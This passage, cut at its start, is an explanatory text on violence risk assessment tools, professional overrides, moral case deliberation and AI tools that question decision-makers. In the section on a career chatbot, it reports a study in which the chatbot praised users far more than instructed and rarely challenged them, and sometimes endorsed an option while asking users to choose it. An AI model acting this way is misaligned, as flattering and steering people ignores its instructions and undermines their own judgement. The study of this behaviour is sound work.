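7. They rate the risk of future violence, of serious physical harm and of imminent violence as low, moderate or high.

Douglas, Hart and colleagues' one-page *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (2013) has a row for "other considerations" under each group of factors and no space for a total. According to the manual for the previous version, "it makes little sense to sum the numbers of risk factors" in clinical work.

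### Which method predicts better

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did about as well or better in all but one. Later reviews of violence and offending had similar findings. However, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, found serious flaws in 89 per cent of the 46 studies of unstructured judgement behind those reviews. Many had not recorded any predictions and instead treated decisions, such as releasing a prisoner, as predictions.

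The same research group then combined 31 studies that had compared the methods directly, covering 45,673 judgements (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*). They found that total scores from risk tools predicted offending better than unstructured judgement did, even after the group allowed for study quality.

It is less clear whether a formula beats a professional who has worked through a fixed list of factors. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later became violent had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

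Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients who had left secure hospitals. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.69 for both the second version of the HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an actuarial tool. They judged 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

This result may be weak evidence about professional judgement. Challinor and colleagues found that 176 of 191 studies of the HCR-20's second version added up the ratings to get a score, against the manual's advice, so researchers were often testing the tool as a formula.

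In *The association between structured professional judgment measure total scores and summary risk ratings*, Chevalier (2017) made a fairer comparison by taking the professional's overall rating and the total score from the same assessments. Across 69 samples with 10,871 people, the AUC was 0.701 for the overall rating and 0.698 for the total score, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the overall rating to the total improved predictions, which suggests that professionals noticed something the total did not include. But Chevalier also cites an earlier meta-analysis of sexual offending, in which the overall rating from one such tool predicted clearly worse than its total. Professionals seem to lose little accuracy by drawing their own conclusions if they first consider the right factors.

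### When officers override a score

Many actuarial tools let a professional override the formula's score. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people in the American federal probation system. Officers overrode the score for 10.6 per cent of them, nearly always to raise the assigned risk level. The researchers then checked who was rearrested within two years.

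| Reason for the override | People | AUC of the original level | AUC of the officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| The officer's own reasons | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offence overrides reduced predictive accuracy the most because officers put 93 per cent of these people in the highest category. When everyone has the same rating, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The policy allowed officers to do this whatever the person's score, so the override worked more like a crude extra rule than a judgement about each individual.

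Officers who overrode a score for their own reasons had to justify it in detail. Their changes did less harm but still made the predictions worse. The most common reason, given in a quarter of cases, was substance abuse, which the score already included. A reviewer at the write-off agency could make the same mistake. The model already adds 0.10 to Mara's estimate if her file records a serious illness, so raising the estimate again because she was ill would count her illness twice.

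The officers may have done somewhat better than these figures suggest. Closer supervision could have prevented some crimes by the people they moved to higher levels. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0 per cent under both sets of levels, but the rate had to be the same because both sets contain the same people. The study also counted all new arrests for crimes, however minor, whereas an officer might reasonably worry more about a small chance of a very serious crime.

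However, other studies have found similar results. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. Where researchers had analysed the overridden cases separately, the AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.593. Excessive caution does not fully explain the drop, because in one Canadian study most overrides lowered the risk level and accuracy still fell.

Professionals' overall ratings predict as well as a total score, but their overrides make predictions worse. One possible reason for the difference is that someone using structured professional judgement weighs all the factors before reaching a conclusion, while an officer who overrides a score starts with a conclusion and may change it because of one striking fact. The studies covered different tools and professionals, though, so they do not test this explanation.

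### How a moral case deliberation works

Hospital staff also face questions that no prediction could answer, such as whether to continue a child's treatment because the guardians want it, even though the staff believe it is futile. In a moral case deliberation, a trained facilitator leads a group through such a problem, asking questions without giving the answer.

*Bioethics education in clinical settings* (Stolper, Molewijk and Widdershoven, 2016) describes a meeting about Harry, a 56-year-old man with an intellectual disability. A year earlier he had moved out of his home while builders renovated it, and staff had promised he could return. He was now doing very well. He worked in the garden and enjoyed helping people, whereas in his old village people had often made fun of him. But he kept asking to go back.

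The facilitator explained the method and agreed on an aim with the group, which included three of Harry's relatives. Marian, his personal supervisor, then described when the problem had felt most acute, during a conversation in the garden three days before. With the group's help, she phrased her moral question as "Do we have to do what is promised to Harry?" She also had to state the drawbacks of each option. If Harry went back, he would have fewer chances to help people and might be mocked again, but if he stayed, staff would be ignoring his wish.

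Next, the others asked about the facts, such as whether Harry's old housemates would return, so they could imagine being in Marian's position. The group then listed what mattered to each person involved and what followed from it. Marian valued honesty, so she should tell Harry when the building work was finished. His family wanted to protect him from harassment. Harry valued independence, which meant he should take part in decisions about where he lived.

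*A pragmatist approach to clinical ethics support* lists the remaining steps. The group looks for alternatives, including unrealistic ones. Each participant then makes an individual choice and gives reasons before the group compares choices. Finally, the group answers the moral question and looks for a shared decision if it needs one. *Evaluation of moral case deliberation at the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate* describes a version with an added evaluation at the end, which the inspectorate tried in eight 90-minute meetings.

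The method gives people many chances to reflect but does less to help them contest a decision. Harry had told Marian very clearly what he wanted and why, but he did not attend the meeting because the organisers thought his disability made it impossible. His relatives and carers spoke for him. Stolper and colleagues say that a facilitator should question whether the group has represented an absent person well, and may suggest checking afterwards. The method also does not revise rules by itself, because Stolper and colleagues regard each answer as temporary and tied to its context. Someone else would have to decide whether the institution should stop making promises like the one to Harry.

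### What evaluations of the meetings measured

People who study these meetings disagree about their purpose, which makes success hard to measure. *Addressing harm in moral case deliberation* describes the main aim as exploring a question together rather than finding a solution, while *What is a High-Quality Moral Case Deliberation* describes it as improving the quality of care.

Much of the research relies on participants' opinions. *Field-Testing the Euro-MCD Instrument* surveyed Swedish, Norwegian and Dutch health workers, 443 after four meetings and 247 after eight. More than 69 per cent rated every outcome on the list, such as better collaboration, as quite or very important. These ratings show what the staff hoped to gain from the meetings, not whether they gained it.

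Randomised trials of similar methods give better evidence. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, randomly assigned nine Swedish hospital wards to hold monthly ethics discussions for six months or carry on as usual. Fifty-eight staff completed all the questionnaires. The discussions made no significant difference to moral distress, the frustration and guilt people feel when they cannot give the care they think is right. On a scale from 10 to 60, ratings of the ward's ethical climate rose from 41.0 to 43.9 with the discussions and fell from 39.2 to 36.8 without them. The trial was small, and staff knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers.

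Another trial, *The effect and comparison of training in ethical decision-making*, assigned 66 nurses with below-average moral reasoning scores to group discussions, lectures or no training. Nurses in the discussion group were more likely to improve on a test of principled thinking than those who attended lectures. The test comes closer to measuring judgement than a satisfaction survey does, but a nurse could reason better on it and still make the same decisions at work.

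Neither trial measured whether patients were treated better. Researchers could ask independent experts to compare the reasons recorded for decisions made with and without a meeting, but not tell them which were which. Researchers could also count how often staff recorded the patient's own view.

The evidence on whether structured professional judgement prevents violence is just as thin. Of the 206 studies that Challinor and colleagues reviewed, only one tested this. After staff on a wing of a maximum-security prison began using the HCR-20, violent incidents there fell from 14 a year to 5. The study covered 47 residents and had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall.

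### What makes a procedure supportive

A good procedure makes people consider more than they otherwise would. The HCR-20 requires staff to consider 20 factors, and a case meeting makes them consider the interests of people who are not in the room. A list can also narrow attention, as the Social Security Administration's three groups did when Gary Quinlivan asked for a waiver. The row for other considerations is therefore important, but staff can easily leave it blank.

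Delaying the verdict also helps. Assessors using the HCR-20 make their overall ratings last, and participants in a case meeting do not choose until they have heard about everyone's interests. Choosing individually before the discussion should also make it harder for a junior nurse to simply agree with a consultant.

Written reasons let other people find mistakes, and they give someone like Mara something specific to dispute. Finally, people need to be able to depart from the form. The studies of overrides give reason for caution about such departures, but they do not show that agencies should forbid them. An agency could require a reason that the score does not already include, and check later how the departures turned out. Researchers have not tested these four features separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

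### How the form takes over

The same form can replace judgement if people have no time to use it properly. Suppose the write-off agency gave its reviewers a list of 20 factors but still allowed them 19 minutes per request. They would have 57 seconds for each factor and no time to think about the whole case, and a manager who counted completed forms would not notice the problem.

*A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx) Tool* cites a survey in which 90 per cent of Britain's medium-security psychiatric units reported using structured professional judgement. It also notes that completing the assessments is a key performance indicator. A unit can meet this target even if nobody reads the assessments when planning a patient's care.

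Fear has a similar effect. *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment* argues that assessors feel they will be punished for failures and never rewarded for successes, so they become more cautious. It also warns that disgust at a patient's crimes can lead an assessor to form an immediate opinion and then find evidence for it. The completed form then looks like a record of careful thought, even though the assessor used it to justify a first reaction.

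Wallace (2013), in *Decision-making technologies*, thinks professionals in health care and child protection have a moral duty to use decision-making tools that have proved their worth, because these reduce avoidable errors. He also thinks the tools can make people feel less responsible for their assessments, so he recommends that professionals deliberate together and make up for one another's weaknesses. This could plausibly reduce box-ticking, but a group that is short of time can still fill in a checklist without much thought.

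### Where formulas should win

Some researchers would remove professional judgement altogether. In 1998 Vernon Quinsey and colleagues wrote that actuarial methods were "too good and clinical judgment too poor" to risk mixing the two. This is a serious argument when the task is to predict whether something will happen and people can later check whether it did. If a formula predicts new arrests better than officers do, letting officers overrule it means supervising some people too closely and others not closely enough.

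A formula can predict more accurately than a judge without including everything the judge might consider, so the complexity of prediction does not rule out using a formula. The United States Supreme Court argued otherwise in 1984, when it allowed judges to detain teenagers before trial on the basis of their own predictions. It said that such predictions depend on many factors and "cannot be readily codified".

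However, prediction alone cannot settle what to do. According to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal*, one meta-analysis found that only 41 per cent of people whom violence risk tools classified as high risk went on to commit a violent offence. If a hospital detained 100 such people, about 59 of them would not have committed a violent offence if released. A better formula could reduce that number, but someone would still have to decide how many harmless people it is acceptable to detain to prevent one assault.

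Harry's case also involved a prediction. Staff could have estimated how likely people in the village were to mock him, and a formula might have done this better. But no later event could show how much weight the promise deserved. Even if Harry had gone back and been unhappy, keeping the promise might still have been right.

The accuracy of structured professional judgement therefore does not show that it would work equally well for moral or legal questions. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* proposes using the method to help experts assess whether a defendant was criminally responsible. A fixed list could keep them from overlooking something, but they could not check their conclusions against a later arrest.

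An organisation can use both kinds of procedure for different parts of a decision. *Moral Dilemmas in Contact-Based Care* describes the moral case deliberations that staff already hold in forensic psychiatry, which treats patients who have committed crimes. Staff could use a risk tool to estimate how dangerous a patient is and a meeting to discuss how much freedom to allow him. The write-off agency could likewise use its model to estimate whether repayment would push someone into poverty, and hold meetings about whether its own delays should count. A weekly 90-minute meeting of five reviewers, held 50 weeks a year, would take 375 hours, or just over 1 per cent of the reviewers' time. Someone with the power to change the rule should attend.

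## Tools that question a decision-maker instead of advising

A moral case deliberation needs a trained facilitator and several colleagues with time to talk, but most reviewers decide alone, with a file and a recommendation on the screen. Software could give these reviewers moral advice, or it could ask them questions and leave the decision to them. Philosophers have proposed both kinds of tool, and researchers have begun to test whether questions help.

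### An adviser that applies its user's values

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes an "artificial moral advisor" proposed by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. Users would enter the principles they accept. The software would then gather information about a situation and recommend whatever best fitted those principles, without being swayed by emotion or bias. Experts would set limits so that it could never recommend killing or stealing.

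In Sparrow's example, Adam's app gave him the opinion of professional ethicists, whereas this adviser would apply Adam's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope its advice would make people think. Someone who wanted to be more altruistic might receive advice to give away most of their disposable income, and would then have to consider how altruistic they really wanted to be.

Liu and colleagues object that the adviser needs a stable set of principles, which people do not have. People weigh their values differently from one situation to the next, and an event such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder can change them quickly. Users might not notice the change until they had acted on advice based on their old settings. Principles also conflict. "Avoid all violence" would rule out tackling an armed attacker, and "avoid racial discrimination" could conflict with a wish to support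 minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such conflicts to be rare, but Liu and colleagues think people's values conflict every day.

This objection is strong against software that stores a fixed list, but weaker against a language model, which can ask about its user's values again in each conversation. Some of the variation is also not worth protecting. If the order of two cases changes a philosopher's verdict, an adviser would help the philosopher by pointing this out.

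Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have a different objection. They think the adviser leaves its users too little to do, because users only have to decide whether to follow the advice and need not understand how their values lead to it. Liu and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users can also ignore the advice or get a second opinion. Users can do either, though, without examining their own reasons.

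### How a reflection machine works

Lara and Deckers prefer a Socratic assistant, which would help people improve their moral thinking through dialogue. If a reviewer said that people who lie should always repay, for example, the assistant could ask whether that includes Cora, whose violent partner forced her to lie. The reviewer would have to defend the principle or revise it.

A reflection machine questions the decision that someone is about to make, without recommending another. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes one for doctors who treat chronic back pain. These doctors already have a tool that compares a patient's questionnaire answers with the results of earlier patients. It predicts how likely the patient is to benefit from surgery, from a programme of physical and psychological treatment, or from no specialist treatment. Surgeons find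 the tool very helpful, but most know that it could give them tunnel vision.

The example is a 40-year-old man who has had back pain for more than a year. The pain spreads to both legs when he walks more than 500 metres and goes away when he rests. He tends to lean forward. The tool estimates that he has a 28 per cent chance of benefiting from surgery. A reflection machine would then work as follows.

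1. The surgeon intends to send him to the treatment programme. The machine receives this intention, the tool's prediction and the patient's data.
2. The machine searches for the weakest evidence for the intended decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have made a large difference, such as a test that nobody has done.
3. It turns the result into a question. It might ask what would explain leg pain that disappears with rest, and whether a scan could confirm it.
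4. The surgeon replies by changing the plan, looking for more information, or keeping the plan for a reason she can now state.

In Haselager and colleagues' story, there was no such machine, and the surgeon sent the man to the programme. A physiotherapist there suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the space around the nerves in the spine. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery the man's symptoms had gone.

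One example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded cannot show how often the questions would help. The same question about another patient might lead to a scan that finds nothing. The machine for back pain was still hypothetical when Haselager and colleagues described it, although an earlier project had produced a technical proof of concept.

The second step is the hardest to get right. Suppose a reviewer is about to refuse Mara, whose estimate is 0.13 when the threshold is 0.2. A reflection machine can use the write-off agency's formula to test which missing facts would change the decision. A second child would raise the estimate to 0.16, still below the threshold, but a serious illness would raise it to 0.23, enough to cancel the debt. The machine should therefore ask whether anyone has checked Mara's health, and not ask about children.

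However, this search would never lead to a question about the agency's three-year delay, because a reflection machine that relies on the same data as the system it questions also misses whatever that data omits. A more general question, such as whether Mara's letter mentions anything missing from the record, could reveal the delay, because the reviewer would do the searching.

Designers therefore need good questions as well as a way to search the data. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) combines Socratic questioning, which examines a person's reasons and assumptions, with a bank of questions for explainable AI, the field that tries to make a system's outputs understandable. A Socratic question for the reviewer might be "What are you assuming about why Mara did not report the overpayment?", while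 a question about the system might be "Which facts lowered her score?" Two medical and three educational researchers gave feedback on the taxonomy. They could judge whether the questions seemed relevant, but testing whether the questions improve decisions would require a trial.

### Challenging the evidence or the conclusion

Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman's "Design for Defeaters" proposes building challenges to a decision system's output into the system. A defeater is information that counts against accepting that output. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in "What is Wrong With Automation Bias?", explain the two kinds of defeater using a system that diagnoses Condition A from a scan. An undercutting defeater, such as a warning that the scan may be unreliable, challenges the evidence. A rebutting defeater, such as laboratory results that fit Condition B better, challenges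 the conclusion.

The difference affects what a reviewer should do next. A note that Mara's income figure is a year old undercuts the refusal, but it does not show that the agency should cancel her debt, since she may now earn more, so the reviewer needs a new payslip. The agency's letter telling Mara that her payments were correct rebuts the refusal, so the reviewer has to weigh it against the reasons for collecting the money.

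Jovchevski and colleagues also divide automation bias into a weak form, in which people follow the machine without looking at the evidence against it, and a strong form, in which they see that evidence but follow the machine anyway because they trust it too much. The paper recommends rebutting defeaters for automation bias because they draw attention to contrary evidence. This makes sense for the weak form, but someone with the strong form has already seen contrary evidence, and seeing it again may not change their decision. An undercutting defeater seems more promising for that person because it gives a reason to trust the machine less.

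People might also defer to the reflection machine itself. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited, because such a machine asks questions instead of stating facts. But a question can contain a claim. A reviewer who is asked "Have you noticed that this income figure is out of date?" may believe that it is without checking.

### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. Medicine used such steps before designers of AI tools did, for example by requiring doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced people's overreliance on AI advice significantly more than explanations of the advice did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

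Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared different forcing exercises in an online experiment with 214 people. Each participant worked through five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, for which an AI system had produced a plan and a draft. The researchers had planted a mistake in three of the five plans, such as a missing step. Participants judged whether the work was ready, did the exercise for their group, and then judged it again. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

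- The first group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it.
- The second chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The third did both exercises.
- The fourth simply clicked "Proceed".

Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful. An agency that chose a tool based on staff preference could therefore easily choose a less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that combining the exercises may be useless or even harmful.

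The experiment measured behaviour and had a proper control group, so it is better evidence than a satisfaction survey. But each planted mistake had a known answer, unlike the question of whether a long delay makes it unfair to collect a debt. The exercise might still help a reviewer who has to decide that question, since "the delay doesn't matter" is an assumption, but the experiment did not test this.

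### A chatbot that kept asking for a decision

In a trial by Serena Soh and colleagues, young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. The researchers randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or to answer nearly identical questions in an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, the chatbot group ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them, with standardised effects of 0.04 to 0.08. They also ended slightly more flexible about their careers.

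In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a conference paper released in September 2026, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) looked for an explanation in the conversations. They tested language models against two human coders, then used the models to label all 17,930 messages.

In the larger study, the chatbot was instructed to keep its replies to one or two sentences, and 72 per cent of them did. It was also instructed not to approve automatically of everything people said and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised or reassured people in 52 per cent of its messages and challenged them in only 1.2 per cent. More than half of the participants were never challenged. In the smaller study, where the chatbot was not instructed to challenge people, it did so in 1.1 per cent of its messages.

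The human coders agreed less about challenges than about any other label, so the exact rates are uncertain, but challenges were clearly rare. The agency could not assume that a chatbot would question its reviewers just because it was instructed to. Nepal and colleagues suggest assigning a second model only to raise one counterargument per session, and counting how many it raises.

The more often the chatbot asked people to choose, the more doubt they had at the end, even after the researchers controlled for initial doubt, age and gender. An increase of one standard deviation in these requests went with an increase of 0.25 standard deviations in doubt (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). The amount of praise had no reliable link with how people fared.

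The online form asked for each decision only once. People replied to the chatbot without choosing 175 times, and it almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, but people expressed these commitments less firmly than their others (3.82 compared with about 4.3 on a five-point scale).

This is a correlation, and Nepal and colleagues do not treat it as proof. Indecisive people lead the chatbot to repeat its requests more often, and they might have ended up more doubtful anyway. The link was also the only one of 32 to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and in the smaller study it was weaker and not significant. A trial that randomly varied how often the chatbot asked for a decision would give a clearer answer.

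More doubt is sometimes a good result. It was a drawback in the career programme, which was meant to help people commit to a plan, but an official who was about to refuse Gary Quinlivan ought to have become more doubtful. A trial of a reflection machine would therefore need to measure whether people came to doubt the decisions they should have doubted. Meanwhile, Nepal and colleagues sensibly recommend limiting the requests and accepting it when someone declines to decide. If someone at the write-off agency declined, the software could pass the file to a case meeting.

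### Reflection before a group discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reported a more encouraging result from a study of 1,173 Americans, who discussed a public policy in 391 groups of three. The policies were police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), and an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

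Participants were randomly assigned to one of three seven-minute activities before discussing the policy by text. Some talked with a chatbot that asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and about how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, on their own. The rest watched an unrelated video. A language model then scored the relevant messages from each group's discussion for qualities such as the reasons people gave and their respect for counterarguments.

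Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that wrote answers alone. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the chatbot made no difference. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot had a 0.38 advantage over the video in groups whose members disagreed at the start, but no clear effect in groups without opposing views.

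People who had talked with the chatbot also reported slightly more empathy for their opponents, and a better understanding of their opponents' reasons, than people who had written alone. Most of the differences in attitudes faded after the discussion, perhaps because talking to real opponents had a similar effect on everyone.

The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favored habits the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check a sample of 108 messages, which reduces this concern. Their experiment shows that seven minutes of questions can improve how people argue, but not that people reached better conclusions.

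The two chatbots had different purposes, which may explain the different results. The career chatbot pressed people to choose a goal and a plan, while the policy chatbot helped them explore an issue and left the arguing to the group. Questions may work better when people do not have to settle anything by the end. But the experiments also used different models and measured different outcomes, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

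### How rarely technology supports reflection

In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) surveyed 134 interactive systems published between 1996 and 2026, including meditation aids, self-tracking tools and AI assistants. Akhtar scored each system on seven qualities, such as whether people set their own pace and whether they could interpret the result for themselves. Only 20 systems met the paper's definition of reflective computing, and only 12 helped people do more than describe an experience. Systems for working with AI and technology designed to persuade scored among the lowest.

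Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples instead of sampling them at random, so the figures do not measure how common reflective tools are. Many of the systems also had other purposes, and a low score does not mean that they failed at those. The most useful finding for an agency is that systems scored much higher when people set the pace, even after Akhtar allowed for system type. Control over pace is one of the seven qualities, which may explain part of the difference. Still, adding a good question to the screen of a reviewer who has 19 minutes per file would not let her set her own pace.

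### Doubt that a percentage cannot express

Delacroix's proposal for software that unsettles its users draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought people experience ethical responsibility when they encounter another person. Software can shield officials from such encounters by turning applicants into scores. She thinks designers should make the encounters easier instead. The write-off agency could try this with little effort by showing reviewers the applicant's own letter before the estimate. Reading the letter might surprise a reviewer into seeing the case differently, although this approach could also favor people who write well.

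A later paper, *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), examines how these systems express doubt. Some doubts can be expressed as a percentage, such as a 70 per cent chance that an infection is bacterial. A percentage works less well when a patient visits her doctor often with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide whether to ask about abuse directly and what to write in the record, knowing that disclosure could put the patient in danger.

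Delacroix and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises because people can reasonably interpret the same situation in different ways. For the doctor, they suggest a message that the pattern of visits is a reason to consider family circumstances and perhaps give the patient more time to talk. For a teacher marking an essay on religious themes, they propose a "contestability indicator" that would separate comments on technical matters such as grammar from comments that depend on a disputed cultural interpretation.

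Mara's estimate of 0.13 reflects only the first kind of doubt. An indicator could show the reviewer that there is a dispute over whether the agency's delay should count, so that they would not mistake a precise number for a complete answer.

One objection is that people can put percentages on moral views too. A reviewer might be 60 per cent confident that a long delay makes it unfair to collect a debt, and philosophers have developed methods for making decisions with such figures. Delacroix and colleagues accept that these methods can guide an individual's decisions, but they fear that combining views mathematically would cut short the conversations through which a profession works out its standards. Their case is more convincing about how useful the figures are than about what can be expressed in numbers. A reviewer who reads "60 per cent" doesn't learn why the delay might matter, and has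 nothing to discuss with a colleague who disagrees.

The paper proposes that members of each profession decide together how their systems should express such doubts. For suspected abuse, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would draft the messages and revise them with experience. This would give people outside the software company some control over the wording. The paper does not report a trial of this approach.

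### Steering by question

A tool that never recommends anything can still influence the decision through the questions it asks. Li and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved on a seven-point scale of agreement with the policy.

| How people spent the seven minutes | Changed their rating during that time | Switched between for, neutral and against | Average change by the end of the discussion |
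|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with the chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 points |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 points |
| Watching the video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 points |

The chatbot clearly led more people to change their minds before the discussion, but by the end, opinions in all three groups had moved about equally far, and the direction of the change did not differ between them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. That is a reasonable reading for this chatbot, which had instructions to stay neutral. But a reviewer who works alone has no group discussion afterwards to correct any steering, and a company could give its chatbot less neutral instructions.

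The career chatbot was less neutral in practice. In 45 per cent of the messages where it asked the person for a decision, it also offered praise or reassurance, often endorsing an option while asking them to choose it.

Even fair questions can steer decision-makers if the software asks them about only one kind of decision. Suppose the write-off agency's reviewers plan to cancel 4,000 debts and refuse 6,000 requests, and that they change their minds 5 per cent of the time when questioned. If the software questions only the cancellations, 200 more people will have to repay, whereas if it also questions the refusals, 300 other people will have their debts cancelled. An agency under pressure to save money could choose the first design and truthfully say that its software never recommends refusing anyone. To detect this, an auditor would need records of which decisions the software questioned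 and which of those the reviewers changed.

### When the questions become routine

Staff may stop taking the questions seriously. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a compulsory conversation with a reflection machine could become another form of rubber-stamping, and that too many defeaters could overwhelm people or teach them to ignore the warnings. They suggest making follow-up questions less predictable and adapting them to the substance of each reply. This might keep people alert, but it would take more of their time. If each exchange took six minutes, questioning 10,000 decisions a year would take 1,000 hours, or about 3 per cent of the reviewers' time, and questioning all 100,000 would take almost a third.

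Asking less often could also make each question more useful. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. If the machine questions all of them, 19 out of 20 questions will concern a decision that was right, and reviewers will soon learn that they can usually carry on. If it questions only the 1,000 that look most doubtful, and these include 300 of the wrong ones, 30% of its questions will concern a wrong decision, but it will miss the other 200.

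Researchers have measured mental effort over a single session, which lasted about an hour in the study by Ghosh and colleagues. None of the experiments described here followed people who answered such questions at work for months, so they did not test for long-term fatigue, though experience with checklists makes that danger believable.

Holding people accountable may keep them alert with fewer interruptions. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. An agency could combine the two approaches by asking few questions and regularly checking a sample of the answers.

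### Losing practice in judging

People learn to judge by making judgements, so a tool that judges for them may leave them less able to do it themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who co-wrote the critique of the artificial moral advisor, calls this moral deskilling. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman make a similar argument from Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom through repeated choices. They argue that if software takes over many small everyday judgements, people may lose the practice that prepares them for larger ones. Delacroix's fear of moral laziness is a version of the same worry.

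Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) also argue, in *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support*, that people already find it hard to tell when an AI system is failing, and that those who have lost their own skill are less able to step in when it does. On this view, an agency that relied on an AI adviser for years could end up with reviewers no longer competent to check its advice.

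All these writers argue that the danger exists, but none of them measures it in moral judgement. They also assume that people were getting good practice from the work they give up. An official who spends 19 minutes on each of 5,000 files a year may mostly be learning to rush. If software handled the routine cases well, the same official could spend more time on hard ones and might get better at judging.

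A questioning tool should do less harm than an adviser, because the person still has to reach the decision and give reasons for it. But it could weaken a different skill, the ability to spot missing evidence. If the tool always asks about gaps, a reviewer may stop looking for them herself, just as drivers who follow spoken directions may stop noticing the route.

An agency could test for this by randomly assigning its reviewers to use an adviser, a reflection machine or neither for six months, then giving them all the same unfamiliar files to review without any software. Independent assessors who did not know which tool each reviewer had used could compare the considerations each group found. If the reflection-machine group found more than the other two groups, they would have learned something from the questions. If they found fewer than the reviewers who had worked without a tool, they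 would have come to depend on the prompts.
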